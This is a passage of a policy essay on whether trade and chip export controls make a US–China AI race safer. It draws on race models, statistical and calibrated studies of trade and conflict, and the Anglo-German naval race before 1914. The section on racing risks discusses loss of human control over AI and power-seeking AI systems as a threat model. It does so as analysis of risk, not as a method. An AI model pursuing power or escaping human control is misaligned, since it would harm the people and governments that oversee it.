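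|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Narrow the gap only | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| Also reduce enmity slightly | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 57% |
| Also reduce enmity a lot | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |

Selling chips makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger percentage than it reduces the gap. In the table, sales that cut the gap by a quarter have to cut enmity by more than a quarter, to below 0.6.

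The model gives both teams the same enmity, but the trailing team's enmity is what limits the leader's safety, because that team decides whether to undercut. For now, the trailing team is China. Chinese officials do treat the denial of chips as hostile. China's commerce ministry said Amodei's September essay was further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on safety while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead.

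Selling chips might not reduce enmity much, though. In the model, enmity is how much worse it is for one side if its rival wins than if it wins itself. A Chinese official could be pleased to get Nvidia's chips and still dread American superintelligence, especially if the winner could dominate the world. A promise to share the benefits of AI addresses this fear more directly, and needn't narrow the gap. Amodei says everyone, including people in China, should benefit from powerful AI. But Anthropic doesn't let Chinese companies use its models, partly because access to a model makes it easier to distil.

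The model also implies that denial has limits. If two American companies are almost level and equally hostile to each other, the small gap between them limits the leader's safety whatever happens in China. The gap with China matters more if enmity between countries is much greater than enmity between companies. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it either.

### Home-grown chips

Opponents of denying chips to China reply that doing so drives the country to make its own. James reports that domestic chips had already taken over the Chinese market by the time the H200s arrived. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry than keep relying on better American hardware.

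Anthropic answers that China began its big chip programmes years before the export controls, and that it still can't make advanced memory in large quantities or get the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Both sides can be right, because if foreign chips are scarce, Chinese firms can dominate their home market while producing far less computing power than Nvidia, as Huawei does.

Beijing's refusals also weaken the claim that denying a country technology causes it to develop its own. China turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell, so it would probably be building its own industry even without American controls. The controls may still have prompted that effort, since a buyer that has been cut off once has good reason to distrust an offer to resume sales.

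Much of this disagreement depends on when dangerous AI will arrive. Anthropic expects AI to transform the world by about 2028, and China is unlikely to catch up in chipmaking by then. If superintelligence is fifteen years away, denying China chips may do little more than speed up its development of a chip industry that Washington can't control, and the United States would have less leverage in the most dangerous period than it has now.

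### Keeping the buyer dependent

Chipmakers argue that the United States should sell China chips in order to keep it dependent on them. Chinese programmers who use Nvidia chips write for its CUDA software, and have to rewrite and test much of their work if they move to Huawei. Every sale therefore strengthens a habit and takes a customer from a Chinese rival. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended H20 sales in 2025 on the ground that Washington should get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. (The analyst Ben Thompson proposes letting China buy from TSMC as well, mainly for the sake of Taiwan's safety.)

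The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News, although Nvidia expects other customers to make up the loss.

The argument partly holds for both routes to catastrophe. A dependent China would lose more by going to war, and Washington could threaten to cut off future chips if Chinese developers ignored an agreement on safety. But a cutoff would slow China's growth without taking away the chips it already had. By Hirschman's logic, a government that knows its supplier wants it to be dependent will also try to limit that dependence, as Beijing did when it held back the H200.

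Renting computing power to Chinese developers would give Washington more leverage than selling them chips. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer within hours and can see roughly how much computing power it uses. The November rule discourages such rentals because they helped Chinese developers keep up. Under the rule, Washington gives up some leverage and information for a larger lead over China, which makes sense only if the larger lead is worth more.

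### Racing as the danger

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the drive to reach superintelligence first is itself the problem. They warn that an American race to build it could end in defeat by China, war, or the loss of human control over AI.

The United States could lose the race, since at most one side can win. According to the paper, China is probably not racing yet, at least judging by what it does and says in public. If that is right, an American sprint could cause China to start racing.

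A race would make war more likely, partly because it would speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could overestimate its own strength and expect to win, which is Fearon's problem of private information. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that fear of a rival's lead would provoke a preventive war, since many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction and few would attack a nuclear power over a computing project. But they think the danger would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

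Bauschard adds that a very large American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. So the large lead that Amodei wants for safety could make a preventive war more likely.

The paper treats loss of control as the gravest of the three. In a 2023 survey it cites, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher. Developers who are racing each other have less time to prevent loss of control, spend less on safety research and keep more of their work secret. Rival governments also find it harder to do safety research together. Because any one developer can release a dangerous system, everyone's safety may depend on the least careful one.

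In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed building a lead in AI and then using it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues are unconvinced, because the plan assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that Washington would care enough about safety to slow down. They find little sign that the Trump administration cares that much. This may be a little harsh, since Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, notes that a White House accord has recommended steps like letting in outside evaluators, as Anthropic has done.

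Their objections are stronger against racing than against withholding chips. Two of them, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, wrote in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a state that races has reason to slow its competitors' AI and to avoid slowing its own. Amodei also proposes slowing China's AI, but he would slow AI at home too. A country could in principle withhold chips and still be cautious, but Beijing sees the chip ban immediately, while American caution is hard to verify and may not last.

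Rendall and colleagues would rather share research on alignment. In the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so even a supporter of the chip ban has reason to export methods for keeping control. Some of these methods would also make AI more useful and so help the rival catch up, but a safety technique that only the leading state can use doesn't protect it from its rival's mistakes.

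## What statistics and calibrated models show

Governments have recorded their trade for well over a century, and historians have catalogued the wars and near-wars of that period, so researchers can check whether countries that trade more fight less. Most researchers count militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Each observation is typically one pair of countries in one year, and nearly all observations contain no dispute.

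Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, plotted world trade against the frequency of military disputes from 1870 to 2001 and found no clear pattern. Trade and conflict both rose before 1914 and both collapsed between the wars. After 1945 trade grew while disputes became rarer, but disputes did not clearly decline further when trade surged in the 1990s. Because world trends settle little, researchers have to compare pairs of countries.

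### Why the correlation misleads

Countries that trade heavily may fight less because trade restrains them. But conflict also destroys trade, so low trade between enemies may be a result of their quarrel, a problem Gartzke calls reverse causation. Hostility can reduce trade even without fighting. Aizenman and colleagues find that hostile acts over trade substantially reduce trade and that retaliation adds to the losses for several months, while routine diplomatic friction has no effect.

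Friendship between countries encourages both trade and peace, so a study that ignores it will make trade look too peaceful. France and West Germany traded heavily after the 1950s and did not fight, but they also had a common enemy, an American ally and elected governments. Neighbours trade more than distant countries and also fight more, since they have borders to fight over, so a study that ignores distance will make trade look too dangerous.

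The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett did the most to establish the statistical case for a commercial peace. Their 1999 work covered pairs of states as far back as 1885. They measured trade within each pair as a share of each country's national income and used the lower of the two shares, reasoning that the less dependent state is freer to start a conflict. They found that pairs with more trade had fewer disputes, after accounting for distance, alliances, democracy and relative power. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) credits them with treating proximity carefully but warns that such results are still correlations.

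Katherine Barbieri had reached the opposite conclusion in 1996, finding that pairs of countries with closer trade ties had more disputes between 1870 and 1938. The results differ partly because she measured those ties by each partner's share of the other's total trade. Suppose two countries each have a national income of 100. One trades 4 in total, including 2 with its neighbour, and the other trades 60, including 6 with its neighbour. By Barbieri's measure the first is more dependent (50% against 10%), although the second would lose three times as much trade if trade with its neighbour stopped. Her measure suits Hirschman's worry about a country with no other customers, like Bulgaria in 1938, while Oneal and Russett's is closer to the opportunity cost of war.

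Barbieri also left distance out. Martin and colleagues point to this omission, and it would push her result in the direction she found.

Total trade figures can also hide the separate effects of exports and imports. Flores (2020), in *Love the buyer and loathe the seller*, found that the two have opposite effects on conflict. As the title suggests, states are gentler with their customers than with their suppliers. If that holds for great powers, China should have more reason for restraint toward the United States than the United States has toward China, because China sells America several times as much as it buys.

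None of this accounts for conflict's effect on trade. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny tried to account for it in 2004 by estimating two equations together, one explaining trade and the other explaining disputes. This method requires each equation to have a variable that affects its own outcome but not the other. They found that disputes reduced trade but that trade had no clear effect on disputes. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in 2010 that the model had not properly accounted for countries' size and the distance between them. When they corrected this, they found that trade did reduce conflict.

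A few variables in one equation could reverse the answer, which is uncomfortable. The reply is persuasive because size and distance do belong in any explanation of who fights whom, but the method still depends on guessing correctly which variables can be left out of each equation.

### Trade with the rival and trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues distinguished trade with a rival from trade with other countries, a difference that matters for decoupling. Trade with a rival raises the economic cost of war with it, while trade with other countries lowers that cost, because a state that loses its rival's goods can buy more from someone else. A government that opens its economy to the whole world may therefore have less reason to compromise with any one country.

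They tested this on disputes between 1950 and 2000. Their main precaution was to compare each pair of countries with itself over time, so that fixed features such as distance or an old grievance could not explain the result. They also used variables that predict trade but should not affect conflict directly. The results supported both parts of the theory. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, they estimated that thirty years of globalisation had raised the risk of conflict by about 20% overall, because trade with other countries raised the risk more than trade between the two neighbours lowered it. For distant countries, the net effect was very small.

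Their theory also predicts that, although globalisation makes local wars more likely, it makes a war involving much of the world less likely, because such a war would cut off the alternative suppliers too. That would lower the risk of catastrophe, but the 20% figure comes from local conflicts and doesn't test the prediction about larger wars.

The economists Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun disagree about openness. In a Cato Institute summary of research they published in 2016, which covers the same half-century, they report that two countries' trade with each other and their trade with the world both promote peace between them. Trade with each other matters more for countries that share a border, and openness to the world matters more for distant ones. They suggest that countries prefer to trade with peaceful partners, so a state that fights one country may lose trade with the rest.

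Much of this dispute depends on how neutral countries behave in a war. Martin and colleagues found that conflict did not significantly raise the cost of trading with neutrals, so they treat that trade as insurance. Glick and Taylor estimated that larger wars reduced trade with neutrals by 12%. The more a war frightens or angers third countries, the closer Lee and Pyun are to being right. A war over Taiwan would endanger shipping and chip supplies across East Asia, and several of China's best customers are American allies, so China could not count on much of this insurance.

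*Atlantic Trade and the Decline of Conflict in Europe*, a study of older wars, also supports Lee and Pyun. It isolates the effect of trade with the New World by using winds and tropical cyclones, which helped or hindered sailing ships regardless of what governments wanted. Between the mid-seventeenth and early nineteenth centuries, the growth of this trade lowered the chance that a conflict would begin within Europe by 19%, from a baseline of 2.3%. Trade with other continents made European states more peaceful toward each other, although their empires were violent on those continents.

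The disagreement affects how to interpret the diversion of trade between the United States and China since 2018. On Martin and colleagues' account, China's lower sales to the United States and higher sales to other countries both reduce the economic cost to China of a war with the United States. But a war would also stop the Chinese trade that now reaches the United States through other countries.

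### Air freight as a natural experiment

The best way to separate cause from effect is to find something that changed trade between some countries for reasons unrelated to their politics. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of air transport, with data on pairs of countries worldwide from 1962 to 2014.

Long-range jets and dedicated freighters made it much cheaper to move goods by air, but some pairs of countries benefited far more than others. A CSIS article that the economist Christopher Meissner co-wrote about his team's study compares Lithuania and Iraq with Germany and Norway. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq has to go round Europe and through the Suez Canal, about 14,000 kilometres, while a plane flies less than 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so air freight made little difference to their trade. The researchers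 use each pair's geography and the progress of aviation to predict how much trade it should have gained. They then check whether the pairs with larger predicted gains became less likely to fight.

They find that when trade between two countries doubles for this reason, their chance of a militarised conflict falls by about 30%, and the conflicts that do occur are less intense. Trade also makes two governments less likely to see each other as threatening competitors, a relationship other researchers call strategic rivalry.

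Of these results, only the one on rivalry is relevant to the race route, because it suggests that trade might lower enmity, as the term is used in the race model. But governments can still want to develop the technology first even if they stop calling each other enemies.

Feng and colleagues assume that cheaper flights affected conflict only through trade. This is doubtful, since cheaper flights also brought students, tourists, migrants and diplomats. If personal contact reduces hostility, it accounts for some of the 30%. Planes can also carry troops, which would bias the estimate the other way.

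The team's second experiment has the same weakness. Until 1985 almost no airline could fly over the Soviet Union, so flights between Western Europe and East Asia took long detours. When Moscow opened its airspace, trade between the two regions jumped, and CSIS reports that the effect on conflict appeared again. Soderlund (2020) studied the same event and found that trade rose even in goods that rarely travel by air, probably because managers could visit customers and suppliers more easily. But shorter flights could also have made it easier for officials to meet. Western European and East Asian states also already had few military disputes with each other, so there was little conflict from which to estimate an effect.

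*International Friends and Enemies* (Kleinman, Liu and Redding, 2020) offers partly independent support. It also uses cheaper air travel, but adds China's arrival in the world economy, which does not depend on planes. In both cases, countries moved politically toward partners whose growth raised their own incomes. Political alignment is a milder outcome than peace, and the income condition may not hold in people's eyes. Many Americans believe that China's growth has cost them jobs, and even extensive trade may not bring countries closer politically if people see it that way.

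According to CSIS, trade reduced the risk most in East and Southeast Asia, with the largest reductions in China, South Korea, Thailand, Myanmar and the Philippines. These countries became more peaceful as they joined global manufacturing. But the Vietnam War also ended, Mao died, and China reconciled with the United States, all within a few years of each other. Since 2014, when the data end, Chinese and Philippine ships have collided repeatedly near disputed reefs, even though the two countries trade a great deal.

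Even with these doubts, this is the strongest evidence yet that trade itself lowers the risk of conflict. Earlier studies could not rule out that peace and trade go together because friendly countries trade more. Feng and colleagues largely can, because they rely on sea distances between countries, such as Lithuania and Iraq, which governments did not choose.

### What 30% amounts to

CSIS gives no baseline risk for the 30% reduction, so the absolute reduction is unclear. If two rivals have a 2% chance of a militarised dispute in any year, close to the figure for early modern Europe, doubling their trade would lower that chance to 1.4%. The table also assumes that halving trade undoes the effect of doubling it.

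| Trade between the rivals | Chance of a dispute in a year | Chance of at least one in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1.4% | 25% |
| Stays the same | 2% | 33% |
| Falls by half | 2.9% | 44% |

This effect is large for rivals but tiny for most pairs of countries, which have almost no reason to fight. If two countries' yearly chance of a dispute is 0.1%, doubling their trade prevents one dispute in about 3,300 years.

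Very few disputes become wars. If one in fifty did, the rivals in the table could expect a war every 2,500 years at their present level of trade, and every 3,600 years if trade doubled. This calculation assumes that trade prevents serious and minor disputes in the same proportion, which nobody has established. Trade might mostly prevent minor disputes, such as those in which governments send patrol boats after each other's fishermen. Or it might have little effect on these but do much more to stop leaders from escalating them, because only a real war would interrupt the trade.

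### A tariff that takes war into account

The estimate by Feng and colleagues is an average over all countries. To study one pair, economists can model its trade and bargaining, then calibrate the model by choosing numbers that match the real economies. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) did this for the United States and China in *The Fragmentation Paradox*.

The model starts after a dispute has broken out. Each government knows what the other's economy would lose in a war but not what the other might gain, such as prestige or territory, so it does not know the other's net cost. Each government announces a net cost. If the two announced costs add up to more than zero, the governments settle, and the one that announced the higher cost gives the other a concession worth half the difference. Otherwise, they go to war.

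Both governments have a reason to understate what war would cost them. Suppose that each economy would lose 14% of its consumption in a war, but that private gains reduce the true cost to 1% for one government and 5% for the other. Under the model's formula for the best announcement, the first government claims a cost of −1.7% (a gain) and the second claims a cost of 1%. The claims add up to less than zero, so the two governments fight, even though their true costs add up to 6 percentage points and almost any small concession would have cost less.

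The chance that a dispute ends peacefully is

((loss to the US economy + loss to China's economy) / η)²

up to a maximum of 100%. Here η stands for how uncertain each government is about the other. Because the formula squares the losses, a 1.5% fall in their total cuts the chance of peace by about 3%.

Mayer and colleagues estimate the losses from war by simulating a conventional conflict between two countries. They assume that damage reduces each country's output by 13%, that trade between the two becomes nearly 60% more expensive, and that trade with everyone else becomes almost 3% more expensive. They leave out deaths. Under these assumptions, a war would have reduced US consumption by 14.4% in 2014, the year the estimated loss peaked. Disrupted trade accounted for only about 1.3 percentage points of that loss.

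The trade figures run from 1995 to 2020. In the mid-1990s China depended on the relationship more than America did, and in the model it had to make concessions worth 0.2% of American consumption to keep the peace. America's advantage shrank as Americans bought more from China, and by 2015 it was gone. The model therefore gives some support to the complaint that trade with China weakened America's bargaining position, but it also implies that the same trade made war less likely.

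In the model, an American tariff that makes Chinese goods 25% more expensive cuts China's exports to the United States to about a third of their former level. America would then lose less from a war. So would China, even if it does not retaliate, because Chinese wages fall and Chinese buyers switch to domestic goods. The chance of settling a dispute peacefully drops from 100% to about 97%.

A large country can gain from a modest tariff even with no risk of war, because it buys so much that foreign sellers cut their prices to keep selling to it. In the model, the best American tariff is 13% on top of 2018 rates if war is ignored, and 8% if the added risk of war is counted. Both figures assume that China does not retaliate. It did in 2018 and 2025, so even 8% is probably too high.

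The advice changes if war is already likely, because a government then gains more by reducing its losses in a war than it loses by making war slightly likelier. In the model, decoupling improves American security only when the chance of a peaceful settlement is 70% or lower and the tariff is below about 20%. The best tariff returns to 13% once that chance falls below 60%.

The result therefore depends on the chance that a confrontation ends peacefully, which nobody knows. Mayer and colleagues assume a value and suggest that diplomats and intelligence agencies should supply a better one. History offers a rough check. The United States and China have had at least four serious confrontations since 1995: the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001, and China's exercises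 around Taiwan in 2022. If each had only a 60% chance of ending peacefully, the chance that all four would, as they did, was about 13%. The true chance for each was probably higher than 60%, though it may be lower in a future crisis.

The results also depend more on the choice of starting point than they seem to. The main version sets η exactly equal to the combined losses in 2018, so peace is certain, but any reduction in trade puts it at risk. If η were just 2% lower, the chance of peace would stay at 100% even after the 25% tariff, and the best tariff would go back to roughly 13%. Decoupling does harm in a middle range between a very safe relationship and a very dangerous one, and the 8% figure comes from one edge of that range.

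Other models give similar results. In *Trade Costs, Conflicts, and Defense Spending*, Seitz, Tarasov and Zakharenko (2013) find that freer trade between two countries makes conflict less likely, so both spend less on arms, and other countries then do the same. This agreement is weak evidence because the models assume that war destroys trade and that leaders care about the loss, and those assumptions lead directly to the conclusion that trade favours peace. The models are more useful for estimating how large the effect could be, which for the United States and China is a few percentage points. Pham and Scholten's warning about self-sufficiency in chips follows the same logic, but these models deal with tariffs on trade as a whole and provide little evidence about a single good that is hard to replace.

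### From ordinary disputes to nuclear war

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949 and China in 1964. Since then the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia) and China have formed three pairs of nuclear great powers, whose years as nuclear pairs add up to about 200. None of these pairs has fought a full-scale war, though Soviet and Chinese troops fought deadly clashes on their border in 1969.

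That is far too little to measure the effect of trade. Suppose the chance of war without heavy trade is 0.5% a year for each pair, and heavy trade would cut it by 30%. The probability of two hundred years without a war would then be 37% without heavy trade and 50% with it, so a peaceful record would barely help distinguish the two cases. Peace has also occurred at both levels of trade. Washington and Moscow avoided war during forty years of very little trade, and Washington and Beijing have avoided it while trading a great deal.

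Researchers therefore have to assume that findings about ordinary disputes also apply to great powers, and there are reasons to doubt this. Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, finds that trade is associated with peace between two democracies, but that the link is much weaker or almost absent for other pairs of countries. Mayer and colleagues allow for an autocrat who enjoys war, and conclude that this preference makes war more likely without changing the effect of a tariff. If Ito is right, the preference does change the tariff's effect, because such a ruler would care less about the lost trade.

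China and the United States also fit the average badly. Their trade in 1990 was 3.6 times its 1980 level, according to *Microchips and sneakers*. Feng and colleagues estimate that growth on that scale should have cut the risk of conflict by almost half, and trade has grown enormously since. Yet the two governments are more hostile now than in 1990. Relations might have been worse without the trade, but something else has clearly mattered more. The obvious candidate is China's growing power, which trade helped to build. These studies also don't measure what leaders expect of future trade, so they cannot test Copeland's theory against the simpler one.

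Mayer and colleagues' model also shows that trade adds little to nuclear deterrence. If each side expected to lose half its consumption, the combined loss would be nearly five times η, and no realistic tariff would make any difference. Yet nuclear powers have come close to war, as over Cuba in 1962, and India and Pakistan have fought in Kashmir since both acquired the bomb. The statistical estimates are most relevant to the early stage of such a crisis, before anyone has decided to use a nuclear weapon. They cannot show whether trade would still restrain leaders once fighting had started.

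The studies with the best methods also begin after 1945, because good trade data and cheap air freight were not available earlier. They therefore leave out both world wars, the only modern cases of total war among several great powers.

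## Britain and Germany before 1914

Critics of the idea that trade promotes peace usually begin with the First World War, which the best statistical studies leave out. Britain and Germany traded heavily, raced each other to build a new kind of warship, and then fought. In a 1908 speech that the historian John Maurer (2014) quotes, Winston Churchill, then a government minister, said the two peoples had "no prize to fight for". He thought fear of economic collapse would restrain even reckless statesmen.

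### How much they traded

The political scientists Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, give trade figures for 1913. Britain did 10% of its foreign trade with Germany, and Germany did 12% of its trade with Britain. Foreign trade equalled about 52% of Britain's national product and 38% of Germany's, so their trade with each other was worth roughly 5% of national product to each. (Copeland gives the same 38% for China today.)

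| Pair, largest trade first | Share of first country's trade | Share of second country's trade | August 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia | 14% | 45% | Enemies |
| Britain and Germany | 10% | 12% | Enemies |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 9% | 37% | Allies |
| Britain and France | 7% | 14% | Allies |
| France and Germany | 12% | 7% | Enemies |

These are the five largest trading pairs among the powers they list, and three of the five went to war with each other.

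Financial ties are harder to measure. German investors financed iron mines at Longwy-Briey in France, near the border. French withdrawals of funds from Berlin during the 1911 Moroccan crisis caused German share prices to fall sharply, and financiers pressed their government to ease tensions.

### The naval race

Germany began building a battle fleet under its navy laws of 1898 and 1900. The first provided for 19 battleships and the second for 38, according to History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War*. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015) explains that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, wanted two large warships for every three British ones. That ratio would make a British attack risky, and Tirpitz thought Britain would then have to accept Germany as an equal world power.

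In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought. It carried ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines drove it at 21 knots instead of 18. It made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Sandhaus notes in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that this erased Britain's existing lead and gave Germany a chance to catch up.

Germany planned three of the new large ships a year under its 1906 law and four a year under its 1908 law. In 1909 many people in Britain suspected that Germany was secretly building faster than planned, while Germans feared a surprise British attack. Britain responded with a huge construction programme. Between 1908 and 1912 it launched 29 battleships and battle cruisers (faster ships with thinner armour), compared with Germany's 17.

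Britain's dependence on imports was one of its reasons for building warships. In 1902 British naval intelligence warned that Germany could quickly arm its new ocean liners and use them to attack ships bringing food and other goods across the Atlantic, according to Brose (2014), in *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*. Britain designed its first battle cruisers partly to catch these liners, which, like data centres today, could be used for peaceful or military purposes.

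### Why the race cooled

Germany ran short of money. Its central government could tax consumption but could not tax wealth until 1913, and it borrowed to pay for half of its new battleships. It also had to keep a large army. In 1913 it spent £78 million on the army and £24 million on the navy, while Britain spent £49 million on its navy.

In the winter of 1911–12, Germany decided to put its army ahead of battleships, according to Stevenson (2016) in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*. After the Moroccan crisis, the fleet seemed to be of little use for putting pressure on other powers. Russia was also recovering from its defeat by Japan in 1905, and in 1910 had reorganised its army so that it could mobilise faster. German spending on shipbuilding fell by 15% after 1911.

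Diplomacy did little to slow the naval race. Germany offered to build ships more slowly if Britain promised to stay neutral in a European war, but Britain refused because its neutrality would have let Germany defeat France and Russia. In March 1912 Churchill, by then in charge of the navy, proposed a "naval holiday" in which Britain would drop five ships if Germany dropped the three it planned for 1913. He made similar offers twice in 1913, and German leaders rejected or ignored all of them. Tirpitz feared that the idea would appeal to his opponents in parliament, and a pause would have put shipyard workers out of work.

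According to Brose, Britain had completed 34 of the new ships and Germany 22 by 1914–15, close to the ratio Tirpitz wanted. Bönker includes ships under construction and gets 45 to 26, which leaves Germany well short of that ratio. Either way, Tirpitz's plan had failed, because the German fleet pushed Britain toward France and Russia instead of making it more accommodating.

Trade had no obvious part in slowing the naval race, and the end of that race did not make Britain safe. Bönker thinks that Germany's defeat in it fed a panic among German leaders about their country's future, and that they would not have taken such risks in July 1914 without this panic. Stevenson puts more weight on the race between the armies, which was still speeding up. The six European great powers raised their military spending by about half between 1908 and 1913. German generals could see their position getting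 worse each year. Russia and France had agreed to build railways that would let Russia's army reach the front up to 30% faster by 1917–18, and in July 1914 the Russian parliament approved a large expansion of that army.

### Did the war start where trade was thin?

Gartzke and Lupu argue that interdependence did not fail in 1914. The war began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which by then traded little with each other. For four decades the more closely connected powers had settled their quarrels without fighting. Britain and France nearly fought over Siam in 1893 and over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in 1898. France and Germany had crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911. In 1904 a Russian fleet fired on British fishing boats that it had mistaken for Japanese warships, and Britain chose not to retaliate. Meanwhile, the weakly connected states of south-eastern Europe fought one war after another,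 including two in 1912–13.

On this account, alliances spread the war. Germany and Russia had each backed down in earlier Balkan crises, and each worried that its allies and rivals no longer took its promises seriously. So Germany tied itself more closely to Austria-Hungary, and Russia to Serbia, though these partners had less to lose from a war. Germany and Russia also each expected the other to give way again. The German foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, thought that the more firmly Germany supported Austria, "so much the more quiet Russia will remain".

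The argument shows that one war cannot refute a claim about probabilities, and that judging the claim requires counting the crises that ended peacefully. Its explanation for those peaceful endings is less well supported. In 1911 the German navy was too weak to take on a France backed by Britain, and Germany's main ally had no interest in Morocco. Russia gave way over Bosnia in 1909 because it had not recovered from the war with Japan. The Balkan states had a collapsing Ottoman Empire to fight over. Gartzke and Lupu acknowledge that they do not trace leaders' decisions to worries about trade, and that evidence of such a link may not exist.

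Germany and Russia, in the top row of the table, are the biggest difficulty. They were the largest trading pair on the list, and Russia did almost half its trade with Germany, yet the choices of these two governments turned a Balkan war into a European one. Gartzke and Lupu can reply that both were bluffing and miscalculated. But each expected the other to back down partly because the other had so much to lose from war. If so, trade made the bluff more tempting. The bargaining model leaves out this danger because it assumes state A knows exactly how likely state B is to fight at any given demand, whereas the governments of 1914 were too confident.

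Serbia's case also fits the coercion view. In 1906 Austria-Hungary stopped buying Serbian livestock to punish Serbia for moving closer to France and Bulgaria. Serbia found other customers, so Austria-Hungary lost its economic leverage, and when the two countries next quarrelled there was little trade left to restrain either of them.

### Whether trade weakened deterrence

Rowe (2005), in *The Tragedy of Liberalism*, goes further than most critics of the commercial peace and argues that globalisation helped cause the war. He accepts much of what liberals say about its domestic effects. In a passage quoted by the Theopolis Institute, he lists their claims that it creates social classes with an interest in peace, spreads values that make it harder for a state to raise and use armed force, and makes politics more democratic. But a state that finds it harder to raise an army also finds it harder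 to deter an attack, so domestic restraint can make war more likely if it leaves a country or its allies looking weak.

Britain fits this description. Its peacetime army shrank from 209,000 men in 1904 to 192,000 in 1913, and army spending fell slightly. But France raised its army from 575,000 men to 850,000 over the decade, even though its foreign trade was about as large as Britain's relative to its economy. Stevenson also finds ordinary political reasons why armies grew slowly before 1910. Germany, for instance, was giving priority to its navy, and Russia had suffered bad harvests and peasant unrest. Trade doesn't seem to have stopped any of the continental powers from arming once they were frightened.

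Rowe's idea explains Britain's credibility better than it explains the size of its army. Gartzke and Lupu write that Germany assumed Britain would stay neutral, partly to protect British commerce, though historians dispute how firmly German leaders believed this. If they did believe it, trade weakened Britain's ability to deter Germany, because German leaders thought Britain had too much to lose by fighting. Angell had tried to persuade both countries that war would ruin them, but it would have been dangerous if Germany thought he had persuaded only Britain.

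### Markets, blockade and German fears

Copeland argues that Germany's fear of losing access to markets and raw materials caused the war. Some evidence supports him. Germany and Russia raised their tariffs against each other in the years before the war, and Germany had begun acquiring colonies late. But German trade was high in 1913, and the military papers Stevenson cites are about Russian mobilisation and railways. Germany's fears about trade and about Russia's army could have reinforced each other, since losing markets would have left Germany less able to pay for an army to match Russia's. On this evidence, though, Russia's army was the more urgent worry in July 1914.

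Germany had better reason to fear that Britain would cut off its trade in a war. From about 1906 the British navy planned a long-distance blockade, which its chief, Admiral John Fisher, called "our great anti-German weapon". Tirpitz's deputy, Eduard von Capelle, wrote in May 1914 that Britain's larger fleet and the prospect of such a blockade forced Germany to stake everything on attack. This is close to what Mearsheimer predicts of a state that depends on vulnerable supplies. Copeland's theory, by contrast, is about trade lost in peacetime.

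The historian Nicholas Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* that British plans went well beyond a blockade. Britain dominated the banking, shipping and communications on which world trade ran, and the navy proposed to cut Germany off from them so suddenly that its economy would collapse, and its army with it. These services were hubs like those Farrell and Newman describe a century later. Other historians dispute that the government ever believed it had a plan for a quick and bloodless victory. Economic pressure, which the Hoover Institution's review of the book compares to a double-edged sword, would also have hurt Britain, because its own economy depended on the same trading system.

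If Lambert is right, the plan also shows how dependence can fail to deter. The navy kept the plan secret, so it could not have made German leaders more cautious. A government that wants to use its control of a chokepoint to prevent a war has to let the other side know what it could do.

### How much trade a war would cost

The opportunity-cost argument assumes that war destroys trade and that the loss is large. Gowa and Hicks (2015), in *Commerce and Conflict*, tested this with new trade data for the First World War. They found that the warring states replaced much of their lost trade by turning to other partners. These substitutes were less efficient, but the cost of adjusting was small next to the other costs of the war.

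Losing all their trade with each other would have cost Britain and Germany much less than 5% of national product, because each could have sold some of the goods elsewhere. That loss was minor compared with a war that killed more than ten million people, and its small size helps explain how such close trading partners could fight. But this estimate does not measure what leaders expected in July 1914, and a government that wrongly expected ruin might still have held back.

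States may keep trading with each other even while they are at war. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* (2021) argues that they often have good reasons to do so, and that these reasons are stronger the more interdependent the two economies are. It concludes that economic ties could not keep a conflict between the United States and China from escalating. That conclusion is too strong as a general rule, since Glick and Taylor found that wars destroy most of the trade between opponents. Still, the paper gives good reason not to assume that a war would destroy the whole value of trade.

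### What carries over to an AI race

The naval race is good evidence that two countries can trade heavily while competing hard in arms. It also suggests that a technical leader can erase its own advantage. HMS Dreadnought outclassed Britain's existing battleships as well as Germany's, so Britain had to rebuild its lead. An American company that finds a much cheaper way to build AI might similarly help its Chinese rivals catch up.

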